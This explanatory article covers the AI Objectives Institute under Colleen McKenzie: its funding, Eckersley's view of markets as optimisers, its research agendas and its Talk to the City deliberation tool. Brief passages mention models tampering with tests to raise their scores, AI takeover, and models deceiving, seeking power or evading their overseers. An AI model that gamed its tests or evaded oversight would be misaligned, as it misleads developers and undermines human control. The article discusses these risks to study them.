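# Colleen McKenzie and the AI Objectives Institute's sociotechnical approach to AI alignment

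## Colleen McKenzie, the AI Objectives Institute and its founding argument about markets

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people want. Most alignment researchers study how to train models and detect when they behave badly. The AI Objectives Institute (AOI), a small American nonprofit that the computer scientist Peter Eckersley co-founded, takes a *sociotechnical* approach, meaning that it studies AI models together with the people, institutions and incentives around them. It does so because a model can do exactly what its owner asks and still leave people worse off, if the owner profits from something that harms them. Colleen McKenzie became AOI's executive director after Eckersley's death.

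### McKenzie, Eckersley and the succession

McKenzie came to this work from product management, not AI research. According to the speaker note for a talk hosted by the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, she spent eight years as a product manager at startups and large companies and has experience developing software, designing interfaces and running corporate operations. Foresight's summary of the talk also includes one of the few views that belong to McKenzie alone. She argued that preferences and votes are a poor guide by themselves, because people change their minds and every method of combining individual rankings breaks some reasonable rule. Deliberation, in which people exchange reasons about a decision instead of only voting on it, can bring out the values underlying their preferences. It is hard to do with many people at once, but she thought technology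 could help, which is the purpose of AOI's tool Talk to the City.

AOI's founding argument about markets came from Eckersley. He had been chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and he helped create Let's Encrypt, a free service that lets websites encrypt their traffic. He then became the first director of research at the Partnership on AI, which brings companies and civil society groups together on AI policy. On his homepage, *About Peter Eckersley*, he described AOI as an organisation to work on AI and "transformations of capitalism", and himself as its co-founder and chief scientist. The page also lists earlier research on why powerful optimising systems might need to be uncertain about their ethical objectives. He carried a similar worry over to the economy, that it optimises very hard for an incomplete goal.

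Eckersley died in September 2022. The entrepreneur Deger Turan then signed on to lead AOI, according to the privacy association IAPP (2023), which was summarizing a Wired article. Turan became president, with Brittney Gallagher as executive director. He had earlier founded a company that forecast shifts in public opinion, and Foresight Institute's *Deger Turan* credits him with building AOI's team, raising funds and developing Talk to the City. In 2024 he became chief executive of the forecasting platform Metaculus, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Vehbi Deger Turan*.

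It is unclear when the leadership passed to McKenzie. Even Turan's departure is slightly unclear, because *Vehbi Deger Turan (Deger)*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, still lists the AOI presidency in its heading but describes it in the past tense in the text. The firmest date for McKenzie is 2024, when she was the corresponding author, with an AOI address, of Curtis, Iyer and colleagues' fourteen-author paper, *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety*. AOI was still active in 2026, when it won a new grant, but it is less certain that McKenzie still holds the post at the end of that year.

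### Who has paid for it

AOI has relied on very few donors. Its steadiest support has come through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises applications and assessments so that wealthy donors can decide where to give, and has no large endowment of its own. AOI's donor was the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn every time. The other large grant came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Objectives Institute* (2023) lists the grant as funding for Talk to the City and Moral Mirror, a prototype for AI-assisted journaling.

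| Year | Funder | Amount recommended | Charity that received the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $485,000 | Foresight Institute |
| 2023 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $492,000 | The Goodly Institute |
| 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $500,000 | not stated |
| 2024 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $538,000 | AOI |
| 2026 | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $312,000 | AOI |

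The early grants went through other charities because AOI did not yet have its own nonprofit status. It gained that status in 2024, according to *Ai Objectives Institute*, its profile on the donation site Every.org. The five recommendations total about $2.3 million, nearly four fifths of it from Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists nothing for AOI in 2025. In 2026, AOI's share was about half of one per cent of the $63.64 million the fund expected to distribute in its main round.

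### The market as an optimiser

An *objective function* is the quantity that an optimising system is built, or behaves as if built, to maximise. For a program that recommends videos, it might be the minutes people spend watching. The words "behaves as if" are important to Eckersley's argument because nobody built the market to maximise anything. Yet economists have long shown that, under competition, buyers and sellers who each look after themselves push output to the level that maximises their combined gain, even though none of them aims to do so.

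The total leaves out many things. If a factory's smoke damages the laundry next door, neither the factory nor its customers pay for the washing. Economists call this an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is missing from its price. Eckersley described the problem in AI terms on the discussion forum LessWrong, writing that some bad outcomes of markets come from components missing from the objective function that those markets systematically optimise. He wanted to "take an algorithmic approach to whether and how to add those missing incentives", and did not conclude that anyone should dismantle markets or capitalism.

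An invented example makes the claim exact. Suppose the buyer of the q-th unit of some good would pay 100 − q for it, each unit costs its producer 20, and each unit does 30 of harm to people who neither make it nor buy it. Competing firms go on producing as long as someone will pay more than 20, so output settles where 100 − q = 20, which is 80 units. Counting the harm, a unit is worth making only if a buyer values it at 50 or more, and that gives 50 units. In terms of objective functions, the market behaves as if it were maximising

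80q − q²/2,

while the quantity that includes everyone is

50q − q²/2.

The two differ by 30q, the missing term. The net benefit to everyone is 800 at 80 units, but would be 1,250 at 50 units.

A tax of 30 per unit puts the term back. Producers now face a cost of 50 per unit and make 50 units, which is the right amount, without anyone planning the market's output. Eckersley's position includes this standard economics of pollution taxes, restated in computer science terms, but goes beyond it.

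Eckersley also argued that the correction can itself go wrong, a point he thought AOI had under-emphasised in its first public statements. He had in mind taxes, subsidies and regulation, as well as private schemes such as product labels or the environmental and social targets that investors set for companies, all of which depend on measuring something. *Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure used as a target tends to stop measuring what it was meant to measure. Eckersley held that such failures in economic policy are "deeply analogous to AI safety failures".

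Suppose the tax falls on the harm that inspectors record, and firms can hide that harm for 5 per unit. Hiding it is cheaper than paying the tax of 30 per unit, so every firm hides it. A unit now costs 25, and output is 75. Recorded harm falls to zero, but real harm falls only from 2,400 to 2,250. The table compares this with the other cases. In the table, the 5 spent on hiding counts as a real waste of labour and materials, while the tax counts as a transfer that society keeps.

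| Policy | Output | Real harm | Net benefit to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 80 | 2,400 | 800 |
| Tax of 30, no hiding possible | 50 | 1,500 | 1,250 |
| Tax of 30, hiding costs 5 | 75 | 2,250 | 562.5 |
| Tax just under 5, hiding costs 5 | about 75 | about 2,250 | about 937 |

The tax that firms can dodge is worse than no tax, because it removes only a little of the harm while firms spend 375 on concealment. Making concealment somewhat harder does not help. If hiding cost 20 per unit instead of 5, firms would still prefer it to paying the tax of 30, the waste would grow, and the net benefit would fall to zero. The policy works only when hiding costs more than the tax, and then it works completely. A regulator who cannot stop the hiding does better with a tax just too small to be worth evading.

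AI developers know this pattern well. A company that wants a model to write good software cannot measure quality directly, so it rewards the model for passing tests. The model may then learn to tamper with the tests, or to write code that does nothing except pass them, raising its score without improving the software. Developers sometimes limit how hard they train against a reward they do not fully trust, which is the counterpart of the timid tax.

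Eckersley thought people on the left and the right disagree about economic policy partly because they start with different estimates of how often markets cause harm by optimising for the wrong thing and how often bureaucracies cause harm by intervening badly. He believed both happen at some rate, and he gave AOI the goal of reducing both. The tax example gives his explanation some support, because whether the tax helps depends on what it costs to hide the harm, which people can investigate whatever their politics. Such facts do not settle disputes about what an economy is for, which Eckersley treated as a separate matter on which AOI would try not to take strong views.

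### The objection on LessWrong

Eckersley wrote this in a thread full of suspicion, under Zvi Mowshowitz's essay *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, about the fund that had given AOI its first large grant. Mowshowitz regarded AOI as harmful, and said in the comments that it meant to bring AI under democratic control and then use it to enforce a political agenda. He opposed doing that with any agenda, and this one in particular. Eckersley answered that the group was trying hard not to have such an agenda and had probably explained itself badly. Mowshowitz agreed to talk, but replied that if AOI had no political agenda, its public statements were highly misleading.

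Another commenter objected to the theory rather than the politics. This person wrote that a market is a group of people pursuing their own interests through voluntary trades, with no "source code" in which anyone could set or change an objective function. On this view, markets fail because the interaction itself makes it difficult or impossible for self-interested people to reach *Pareto efficiency*, a state in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, and not because a designer gave them the wrong goal. The commenter asked Eckersley to explain his view to someone who thought this way, and asked how well AOI knew the large economic literature on market and government failure. Eckersley did not answer publicly on the forum. As of April 2026, his account there, pde, had only two comments, the greeting to Mowshowitz and the statement about markets that prompted the objection.

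A market has no source code in which to write a goal, as the objector says, but people can still intervene in it. A tax changes what each trader stands to gain, and in the example that is enough to move the whole market from 80 units to 50. AI is also less different from markets than the objection implies. Developers write a training objective into their code, but nobody writes in the resulting model's goals. Those goals emerge from an enormous number of small adjustments and may not match what the developers rewarded. In both cases, people adjust incentives from outside and wait to see what behaviour results.

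In the example, the claim about strategic interaction is another description of the same failure. The people harmed would be willing to pay producers to cut output from 80 to 50, and both sides could benefit. They don't make this deal because there are many of them and each would rather let the others pay. The missing term shows a regulator what the market leaves out, and the failure to bargain explains why it stays left out. Thinking in terms of a missing term suggests a tax, while thinking in terms of failed bargains suggests better ways for large groups to find out what they agree on and act on it.

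In other cases, describing the market as having a single objective doesn't work. According to the theory of the second best, which the objector cited, when one problem in an economy remains unfixed, correcting another can make matters worse. If one firm holds the whole market in the example, it restricts output to keep the price up and makes 40 units, already fewer than the ideal 50. A tax of 30, which is the missing term at exactly its correct size, cuts output to 25, further below the ideal, and lowers the net benefit to everyone from 1,200 to 937.5. Raising output to 50 would take a subsidy of 20 per unit, even though the product harms bystanders.

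Concealment causes another problem once inspectors can respond to it. When many firms hide their harm, inspections are worth the money. When inspections are common, firms stop hiding it, so the inspections look wasteful and the authorities cut them back. This cycle can repeat indefinitely, and there is no quantity that the system as a whole is maximising. This is awkward for Eckersley because his comparison with AI is most illuminating when firms game the rules, which is also when it stops being accurate to picture the market as one optimiser.

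In a separate discussion of AOI, under Rohin Shah's *Building AIs that learn and think like people*, an issue of the weekly *Alignment Newsletter*, a commenter also raised a practical difference. The commenter doubted that ideas for reforming capitalism would do much for AI alignment, because reformers have to treat human beings as black boxes, while AI researchers can in principle examine a model's internal workings, or copy it and check whether the copies use a concept consistently. A method limited to what also works on an economy would lose those advantages. The commenter thought it more plausible that alignment research could help improve capitalism. This seems a fair criticism of the analogy as a source of technical methods, but it does not apply to Eckersley's use of the analogy as a warning about measures and targets.

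Later writers have kept much of what was useful in the comparison without claiming that a market is a kind of AI. In a chapter for the Oxford Handbook of AI Governance, Korinek and Balwit distinguish direct alignment, meaning that a system serves whoever operates it, from social alignment, meaning that it serves society more widely. The factory in the example is well aligned directly but badly aligned socially. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, uses principal-agent theory from economics, which studies what happens when one party delegates a task to another with its own interests and better information. LaCroix traces misalignment to objectives, information and principals, the people on whose behalf a system is supposed to act. In the tax example, the market's objective omits the harm, the inspectors lack information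 about it, and the people harmed are not among the principals. This analysis identifies the same problems as Eckersley's version without assuming that the market maximises anything.

The stronger idea, that markets themselves should be aligned, still has a few followers. Shallow Review's *Aligning what?*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, puts AOI in a group that regards cultures as partly agent-like and markets as "intelligence-like", and estimates that the whole group amounts to between five and ten full-time workers. AOI also grew unhappy with the word "alignment", and Grietzer (2024) set out its complaints in *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*.

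Every version of the tax example also assumes that someone already knows the harm is 30. In practice, neither the market nor the tax office starts with that number, so someone has to decide who counts as harmed and how much weight to give their losses. Eckersley recognized this gap and distinguished disputes over which goals an economy should pursue from the question of how a society should choose them. He allowed that AOI might, carefully, take its own positions on the second question, which is also the subject of McKenzie's case for deliberation.

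## The research agendas of 2023 and 2024 on institutions and AI models

In February 2023, five months after Eckersley's death, AOI published a white paper called *A Research Agenda for the Production of a Flourishing Civilization*. AOI argued, much as Eckersley had, that people will use AI to change how they organise themselves, so the problems of technical and social systems will increasingly overlap. It hoped that solutions in one would carry over to the other. In a later post introducing its research, AOI explained how it meant to choose projects. Both documents give the institute's position, which is not necessarily McKenzie's.

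AOI's guiding principle was *differential technological development*, which means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. AOI liked this strategy because it does not require an exact forecast of a technology's effects and researchers can apply it at any stage. The strategy also avoids directly opposing existing incentives, though AOI saw it as a complement to changing them, which had been Eckersley's aim.

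AOI planned a paper that would treat the choice as a repeated game. In each round, a civilisation uses a capability that either strengthens or weakens its autonomy in later rounds. An invented example shows why the order might matter. Autonomy starts at 1, and the benefit of each technology is multiplied by the autonomy people have when they adopt it. A persuasion tool has a benefit of 10 but halves autonomy, while a tool for checking where content comes from has a benefit of 2 and raises autonomy by 50%. Adopting the persuasion tool first gives a total benefit of 10 + 2 × 0.5 = 11, and adopting the checking tool first gives 2 + 10 × 1.5 = 17. In either order, society ends up with both tools and an autonomy of 0.75.

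It is harder to tell which technologies are protective. Peli Grietzer, a former research fellow at AOI, later gave the example of researchers who help AI understand rich social contexts and may also be helping it deceive and manipulate people. A rule about which technologies to develop first helps little if the same research is both protective and dangerous.

AOI ruled out research into making models more powerful, and had no plans for technical alignment work or *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model, except where these connected with institutions. Its projects included Talk to the City, meant to help large groups deliberate; Moral Mirror, for journaling; and Lucid Lens, meant to help people understand where content came from and what its makers intended. AOI also planned war games about the arrival of very capable AI, a prototype of a modular AI system with human checks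 between its parts, a supply chain observatory, and a study called Markets as Learning Optimizers.

### Supply chains and markets that learn

According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *AI Supply Chain Observatory* (2023), the supply-chain project aimed to find early warning signs and root causes of serious disruptions, and to give practitioners a place to share ways of preventing them. Its concerns included panic buying, AI-assisted price arbitrage and *bullwhips*, in which a small change in what customers buy grows as it passes up the chain.

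Suppose a shop sells 100 boxes a week and keeps two weeks' sales in stock. When sales rise to 110, it orders 110 boxes to replace what it sold and another 20 to raise its stock. The wholesaler follows the same rule, so when the shop's order rises from 100 to 130, it orders 190 from the factory. A 10 per cent rise in sales has led to a 90 per cent rise in factory orders, although each firm followed a sensible rule. Automated ordering could speed up such swings without making any single decision worse.

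Some evidence suggests that the arrangement around an algorithm does matter this much. The CyberCat Institute, a research group that builds economic models, pointed out in *AI Safety Meets Value Chain Integrity* (2023) that decisions can look independent when they all come from one supplier's software or one language model. Earlier research had found that simple pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices above the normal competitive level. CyberCat found that this effect depended on the training method and vanished when the algorithms trained independently. The group does not mention AOI.

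AOI described Markets as Learning Optimizers as a comparison of how AI and social systems optimise. Computer scientists had already built markets that learn. In Eric Baum's Hayek machine of 1999, small programs bid for the right to act and collect a reward. The winner pays the program that acted before it, so a program can profit from a useful early move even if the reward comes much later. The machine has an objective in its source code, which the objector on LessWrong said ordinary markets lack. But it works because a designer chose the reward, so it doesn't answer the objection for an economy that nobody designed.

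AOI does not appear to have published finished results from either project. Its more visible output in 2023 was Talk to the City and a conference presentation by Leshinskaya and Chakroff on how language models represent what is morally good or pleasant.

### Six problems called alignment

On 5 February 2024 AOI published the essay in which Grietzer explained its unhappiness with the word "alignment". The essay drew on internal writings by TJ (tushita jha), AOI's former research director. Grietzer listed six problems that different people call "the alignment problem":

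- preventing AI agents from taking over because of goals that emerge on their own;
- making the way AI processes information intelligible to people;
- getting AI to solve problems reliably, as its user or designer specifies them;
- ensuring that AI enhances human agency and does not erode it;
- getting advanced AI agents to learn a human *utility function*, a numerical measure of how much people value each possible outcome;
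- ensuring that AI leads to good outcomes for society as a whole and over the long term.

Progress on one of these may not help with the others. Many mainstream researchers count making a model more reliable at its tasks as alignment work, while researchers worried about takeover may dismiss the same work as making AI more powerful under a safer name. Grietzer thought both sides should state how they believe reliability relates to takeover, which they can avoid doing by arguing over what counts as alignment.

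The main target was what AOI called the "Berkeley Model", after the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. In this model, advanced AI agents either have a human utility function or are motivated to take over, so the central task is to teach them human values. Grietzer acknowledged that the model had become less dominant among technical researchers, but thought it still shaped discussions of strategy.

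Grietzer first objected to *content indifference*, the assumption that engineers can work out how to give an AI any set of values while somebody else decides which ones. Some values may be easy to convey with one training method and nearly impossible with another. If so, the choice of method already favours some answers to the political question of which values an AI should have.

Grietzer also disputes that value learning is the bottleneck. People manage to be kind and helpful to friends without knowing everything their friends care about, so complete knowledge of someone's values may be unnecessary. It is also not enough, because an AI could understand human values without caring about them. This second point is stronger than the comparison with friends, who already have a great deal in common and usually don't have overwhelming power over each other. CHAI's founder, Stuart Russell, proposed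 machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore accept correction, which doesn't require complete knowledge. Grietzer's criticism therefore applies better to the simplified picture of value learning than to Russell's proposal.

The last objection is to *context independence*, the assumption that researchers can study an AI's goals apart from the society that builds and uses it. Grietzer pointed out that a language model reaches the public with further training, added instructions, an interface and a culture of users around it, and that its effects come from the combination. Companies, governments and political conflicts shape those additions. AOI kept Eckersley's worry about profit-seeking and added bureaucratic, ideological and reputational pressures.

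Grietzer admitted that this view also has a hidden assumption, which is that advanced AI will be "at least minimally controllable". Otherwise a company could not use it to pursue profit. Technical safety work therefore has to succeed to some extent before institutional questions become the important ones. AOI accepted this, and expected the future of AI to depend on both safety engineering and institutional reform. It was reluctant to call the reform "institutional alignment", because the term suggested getting everyone to carry out a utility function somebody had already chosen. Grietzer preferred the capabilities approach of Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen, which judges institutions by what people are actually able to do and be.

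### The 2024 agenda

The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* came largely out of discussions at the 2023 Berkeley workshop of CHAI, the group behind the model that Grietzer criticised. Participants wanted to connect AI ethics researchers, who had concentrated on matters such as bias, privacy and fairness, with AI safety researchers, who had concentrated on losing control of very capable systems. The two groups often disagreed, so Curtis and colleagues looked for research that both might support.

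Three of the fourteen authors, Bruno Marnette, McKenzie and Turan, gave AOI as their affiliation. The names are in nearly alphabetical order, so Curtis being listed first does not show that Curtis led the work. No proposal is attributed to an individual, and none is clearly McKenzie's.

The authors kept fifteen proposals, leaving out ideas that had little support among participants or that no contributor was available to discuss in depth. They also excluded anything that did not involve new research, such as creating public institutions or changing the structure of companies. That rule is reasonable for a research paper, but it removes much of what Eckersley's argument seemed to call for.

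| Group | Proposals |
|---|---|
| Effective AI governance | Methods for combining preferences; liability law; experiments on deliberation; democratic governance across borders; required feedback from affected groups before release; support for whistleblowers; system designs that people can review |
| Understanding AI systems | Interpretability; accident analysis; public understanding of AI; evaluations of safety and dangerous capabilities; evaluations of reward models, which score a language model's answers during training |
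| Improving AI's social impacts | Measuring people's experiences of social media and language models; tools to reduce polarisation; preventing manipulation |

**Experiments on deliberation.** The authors note that formal methods for combining preferences cannot settle who has a say, how to measure what they want, or how to add it up. Even a group of three can fail to settle on an option. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cal are choosing between strict, moderate and lax rules for releasing AI models. Ana ranks them strict, moderate, lax. Ben ranks them moderate, lax, strict, and Cal ranks them lax, strict, moderate. Majorities prefer strict to moderate, moderate to lax, and lax to strict, so every option loses to another. If discussion persuades Cal that moderate rules would be better than strict ones, moderate rules beat both alternatives. The group then has an answer without full agreement, since Cal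 still likes lax rules best.

Discussion could just as easily create a cycle, or lead people to defer to whoever talks most, so the paper calls for experiments. It proposes that researchers decide what a good process should achieve, test processes against that standard, and share the results in a form policymakers can use. Institutions would then have to give the best processes real power over decisions about AI. Otherwise, the paper warns, companies could use public consultation for "democracy washing". By 2023 Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic were already running or funding public consultations, including the Recursive Public pilot.

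The agenda does not define "robust" agreement. Researchers could test for it by repeating the process with different people, rewording the question or returning some months later, and checking whether the conclusion holds. They would also have to separate the software's effect from the facilitator's. In their proposal on polarisation, Curtis and colleagues cite a review in which most studies suggest that deliberation needs good facilitation to reduce polarisation. If a trial gave one group both a new tool and a better facilitator, researchers would struggle to tell how much the tool had contributed.

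When an AI system causes harm, the authors want investigators to examine the surrounding organisation as well as the faulty component. This includes how people made decisions and what the organisation's culture encouraged, which investigators may miss if they stop at the component. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, for example, investigators examined NASA's decision to launch as well as the rubber seals that failed. The authors propose adapting the engineer Nancy Leveson's Systems Theoretic Accident Model and Processes, which treats safety as a problem of control. An investigator using it asks who was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, what information they had, and why their control failed.

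This approach suits harms that no single part of a system causes. For example, a recommendation system shows someone angry videos because they watch them, and the person watches more because the system keeps showing them. Looking at the software or the user alone would miss the loop. The bullwhip has the same form. The authors suggest adding templates for this kind of analysis to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They also stress that monitoring has to be in place before an accident, because otherwise the evidence may not exist. Companies hold most of that evidence, so this proposal probably depends on the ones about liability and whistleblowers.

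Developers usually give a model its values indirectly, through large amounts of training data that reflect many people's judgements, so it is difficult to see whose opinions prevailed. Curtis and colleagues propose designs that divide the work among separate AI tools, none of which people have to trust. One tool helps people write a specification of what they want, another proposes a solution, and a third produces a proof that the solution meets the specification. People can inspect each stage and revise the specification before anything acts on it. The best-known of these designs is David "davidad" Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, which AOI was prototyping for supply-chain economics.

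A hospital group might use such a system to order medicine, with a specification that requires ten days' stock at every site and caps each supplier at 40 per cent of orders. If the government also required 60 per cent to come from domestic firms, and there were only one domestic firm, no plan could satisfy every rule. A model trained on past orders might break one of the rules without alerting anyone, while the modular system would expose the conflict and leave people to decide which rule to relax. This is a good argument for the design, and it also shows why AOI would want better methods of deliberation alongside it.

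But the proof shows only that a plan meets the specification according to a model of the world. If the model assumes demand never doubles and it does, the shelves can end up empty even though the proof is valid. The proof also doesn't protect anything people forget to specify, which is the problem of the missing term in Eckersley's account of markets. The authors say that such systems are not enough to make decisions democratic.

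### Takeover, priorities and missing expertise

The agenda does address AI takeover. Curtis and colleagues discuss loss of human control, call for tests of deception, power-seeking and a model's ability to spread copies of itself, and want interpretability researchers to look for hidden goals. The modular design is based on the premise that its AI components can't be trusted. These proposals would be useful to someone whose main fear is takeover, but they are a minority of the fifteen proposals, and the authors do not explain how they would control a system that was more capable than its overseers and trying to evade them.

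Accident analysis is particularly poorly suited to preventing a takeover, because it relies on people learning from failures, and a successful takeover might leave nobody able to apply the lesson. Institutions still affect the risk. A company that fears losing a race may cut its tests short, and an employee who expects to be sued may stay silent about the results. Better institutions could make takeover less likely, but they can't replace a technical method of control, and AOI had chosen to leave most of the work on such methods to others.

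The lack of priorities seems to me a more serious weakness of the document as an agenda. The 2024 paper gives no ranking, budget or timetable, and for most proposals it doesn't define what would count as success. In 2023 AOI had said that much of its research was about finding the best order in which to develop technologies. The paper would be little help to a funder choosing which two of the fifteen proposals to support. It is more useful as a guide to where two research communities might cooperate.

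The selection of research directions also reflects who was available to write the paper. The proposal on measuring people's experiences extends surveys by the Neely Center at the University of Southern California, where one author, Ravi Iyer, worked. The proposal on reviewable designs names projects at AOI and at Atlas Computing, the organisation of another author, Evan Miyazono. These authors knew the work well, but their availability is a weak basis for thinking that these are the fifteen most promising directions.

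The authors concede much of this under limitations. They say the list is far from exhaustive and that their backgrounds centre on safety, risk and harms from existing systems. They wanted more help from specialists in social justice, legal theory and international governance, a significant gap in a paper that makes proposals on liability law and transnational democracy. They also say they overlooked the beliefs and values that drive AI development, and the complexities of individual preferences. The second omission is surprising given McKenzie's doubts about relying on preferences.

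### Later work on aligning institutions

The closest later effort comes from the Meaning Alignment Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by Joe Edelman. Its supporters call aligning AI systems together with the institutions around them *full-stack alignment*, which Edelman discusses in The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 325*. The institute's *Five Levels for Full Stack Alignment* describes a field-building effort based on "thick" models of choice, which try to represent both people's choices and the values behind them. These values are close to what McKenzie hoped deliberation would bring out.

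The Meaning Alignment Institute also suggests a sequence of work, which AOI's agenda lacks. Researchers would develop a technique, build a working example, test whether it deserves people's trust, and only then write a paper advocating a policy. The plan's author believes a shortage of technical contributions is the main obstacle to policy. AOI's experience gives some reason to doubt this, since its agenda had plenty of technical ideas but left out the institutional changes needed to put them into practice.

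The two groups encountered the same ideas early on, but there is no clear sign that full-stack alignment grew out of AOI's agenda. The traceable influence went in the other direction, as Curtis and colleagues cite Edelman and Oliver Klingefjord's 2023 proposal for training models on a map of people's values.

Economists have made similar arguments. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) compares a reward for an AI with a contract between an employer and a worker. Neither can cover every situation, so an AI may optimise very effectively for something its designer did not intend. Courts and social norms fill some of the gaps in human contracts. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield had compared alignment with incomplete contracts in 2019, before AOI received its first grant, and the 2024 agenda cites their work. LaCroix's 2026 principal-agent analysis belongs to the same economic tradition.

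*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, by researchers in Spain, the United Kingdom and Germany, makes a more radical argument. According to Devdiscourse's *Capitalist incentives could push AI toward catastrophic outcomes*, the researchers hold that an economy devoted to growth, profit and market dominance could undermine efforts to make AI serve humanity. Eckersley had a similar fear about profit-seeking, but his remedy did not require giving up economic growth.

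## How Talk to the City turns many opinions into one report

McKenzie made the case for deliberation in "Scaling Deliberation", a talk at a Foresight Institute workshop and apparently the only one McKenzie gave there. Foresight Institute's *Scaling Deliberation @ Intelligent Cooperation Workshop* lists the talk under recordings without a date, with a one-paragraph summary that outlines McKenzie's argument but includes none of the examples.

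One of McKenzie's complaints about voting was that it runs into "social choice dilemmas". Ana, Ben and Cal faced one when choosing between strict, moderate and lax rules for AI models, because each option lost to another by two votes to one. Suppose they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. If they start with strict against moderate, strict wins and then loses to lax. Starting with moderate against lax makes strict the final winner, and starting with lax against strict makes it moderate. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result without anyone changing their mind.

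The cycle depends on Cal, who likes lax rules best but prefers strict rules to moderate ones. Ana and Ben both rank the options by how far they are from their favourite on a scale from strict to lax. The economist Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that if an odd number of voters all do this, one option beats every other. So the three can escape the cycle without agreeing on the rules, as long as they all see the choice as one between more and less strictness, and discussion might help them see it that way.

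Cal may have a good reason for the odd ranking, though. Perhaps moderate rules would create as much paperwork as strict ones but stop few dangerous models. If that persuades Ana and Ben that paperwork matters as well as strictness, the three no longer rank the options on a single scale, and the cycle may remain. But someone can now suggest strict tests for the most powerful models and no paperwork for the rest, which all three might prefer. Nobody could have suggested this on a ballot limited to three options. If no such option exists, the group still has to vote.

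Deliberation is also hard with many people. If 2,000 members of a union met for two hours, each could speak for 3.6 seconds. In groups of ten, each could speak for 12 minutes but would hear only one of the 200 conversations. Citing the political scientist James Fishkin, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI Mediation for Deliberation* describes a "trilemma" in which broad participation, meaningful deliberation and political equality often trade off against each other.

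The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, regards AI summaries as a partial solution and gives Talk to the City and Polis as examples. Polis is an online platform where people vote on each other's short statements and are grouped by how they voted. Deger Turan, then at AOI, wanted people to be able to say more than a short statement allows, and argued in *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, from Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, that democratic input longer than a tweet required summarisation.

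### Four replies from a union

AOI began designing Talk to the City in February 2023, according to its *Process Card*, a description of the tool that AOI updated in May 2024. The card lists McKenzie first among seven developers and as the contact for questions. AOI's earlier product page, *Talk to the City*, names Bruno Marnette as team lead.

AOI meant the tool for leaders of groups, from unions to government agencies, who don't yet know which issues matter most and don't want to decide that in advance by asking narrow questions. The card's sample question for a union is "What should be our top priorities for improving workplace conditions?" The table shows four invented replies and what the tool might produce from them.

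| Member | Reply | Claims | Topic and subtopic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | The loading dock passes 35°C in July, and we get Monday's shifts on Friday night. | The loading dock is too hot in summer. Workers learn their shifts too late. | Physical conditions: heat. Hours: scheduling. |
| Eli | Publish the rota two weeks ahead. I can't book childcare. | The employer should publish rotas two weeks ahead. | Hours: scheduling |
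| Farah | Don't fix the rota. I live off the extra shifts that come up at short notice. | Fixed rotas would cost workers extra shifts. | Hours: scheduling |
| Gus | My supervisor says heat is part of the job. I've nearly fainted twice. | Heat is making workers ill. | Physical conditions: heat |

A union officer puts the replies in a spreadsheet and uploads it. A large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and can read, summarise and write it, then extracts *claims*, each a short statement of one opinion. Dana's reply contains two complaints, so it produces two claims. The model groups the claims into topics and subtopics and merges duplicates.

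The officer can edit the instructions at each stage, including those that set how readily the model merges claims. Merging Dana's scheduling claim with Eli's shortens the report but may drop Eli's request for two weeks' notice, while keeping them separate means readers read nearly the same point twice.

The report links each claim to the words that support it. Someone who doubts that fixed rotas would take extra shifts away from workers can open Farah's reply and see that Farah relies on the income from those shifts. With video interviews, the link can lead to the relevant moment in the recording.

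The tool also looks for disagreements between groups of respondents and suggests *cruxes*, the points those disagreements depend on. Here the crux might be whether the employer should fix the rota two weeks ahead. Dana and Eli would probably agree, Farah would not, and Gus has not mentioned it. A ballot would record only two votes to one for fixed rotas. The replies also show that Eli needs predictable hours and Farah needs extra ones, so the union could ask for a fixed rota with a voluntary list for late shifts. McKenzie hoped that collecting reasons as well as preferences would help in this way, although here somebody still has to read the replies and think of the compromise.

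The union then publishes the report, and anyone can download the data behind it. Members can check how their replies were summarised, but publication could also reveal who they are. Gus's supervisor might well recognise the remark about the heat, so the officer would need to remove such details before uploading the replies.

AOI put the usual cost at under $10 for about 100 paragraph-long responses. At that rate, a report on replies from all 2,000 members would cost less than $200. *Talk to the City*, GainForest's instructions for its own copy of the code, gives a running time of 30 seconds to 15 minutes. A team of human analysts would need much more time and money, and many small groups could not afford one.

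### Grouping opinions and finding disagreements

An early version of Talk to the City grouped opinions by statistical similarity and displayed them as a map. In *Talk to the City*, nishio, a Japanese user of the tool, identifies the method as BERTopic, which relies on UMAP and HDBSCAN. The software turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. UMAP shortens the lists in a way meant to keep similar ones close together, and HDBSCAN treats each crowded area as a cluster. It can find a tight cluster of near-identical complaints about heat as well as a looser one about management. Nobody has to choose the topics beforehand, and nishio describes the results as fairly stable when the settings change.

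However, similar texts can express different opinions. Eli's and Farah's replies are both about fixing the rota, so they could easily land side by side on the map. That would help a reader find the subject but hide Eli and Farah's disagreement about it.

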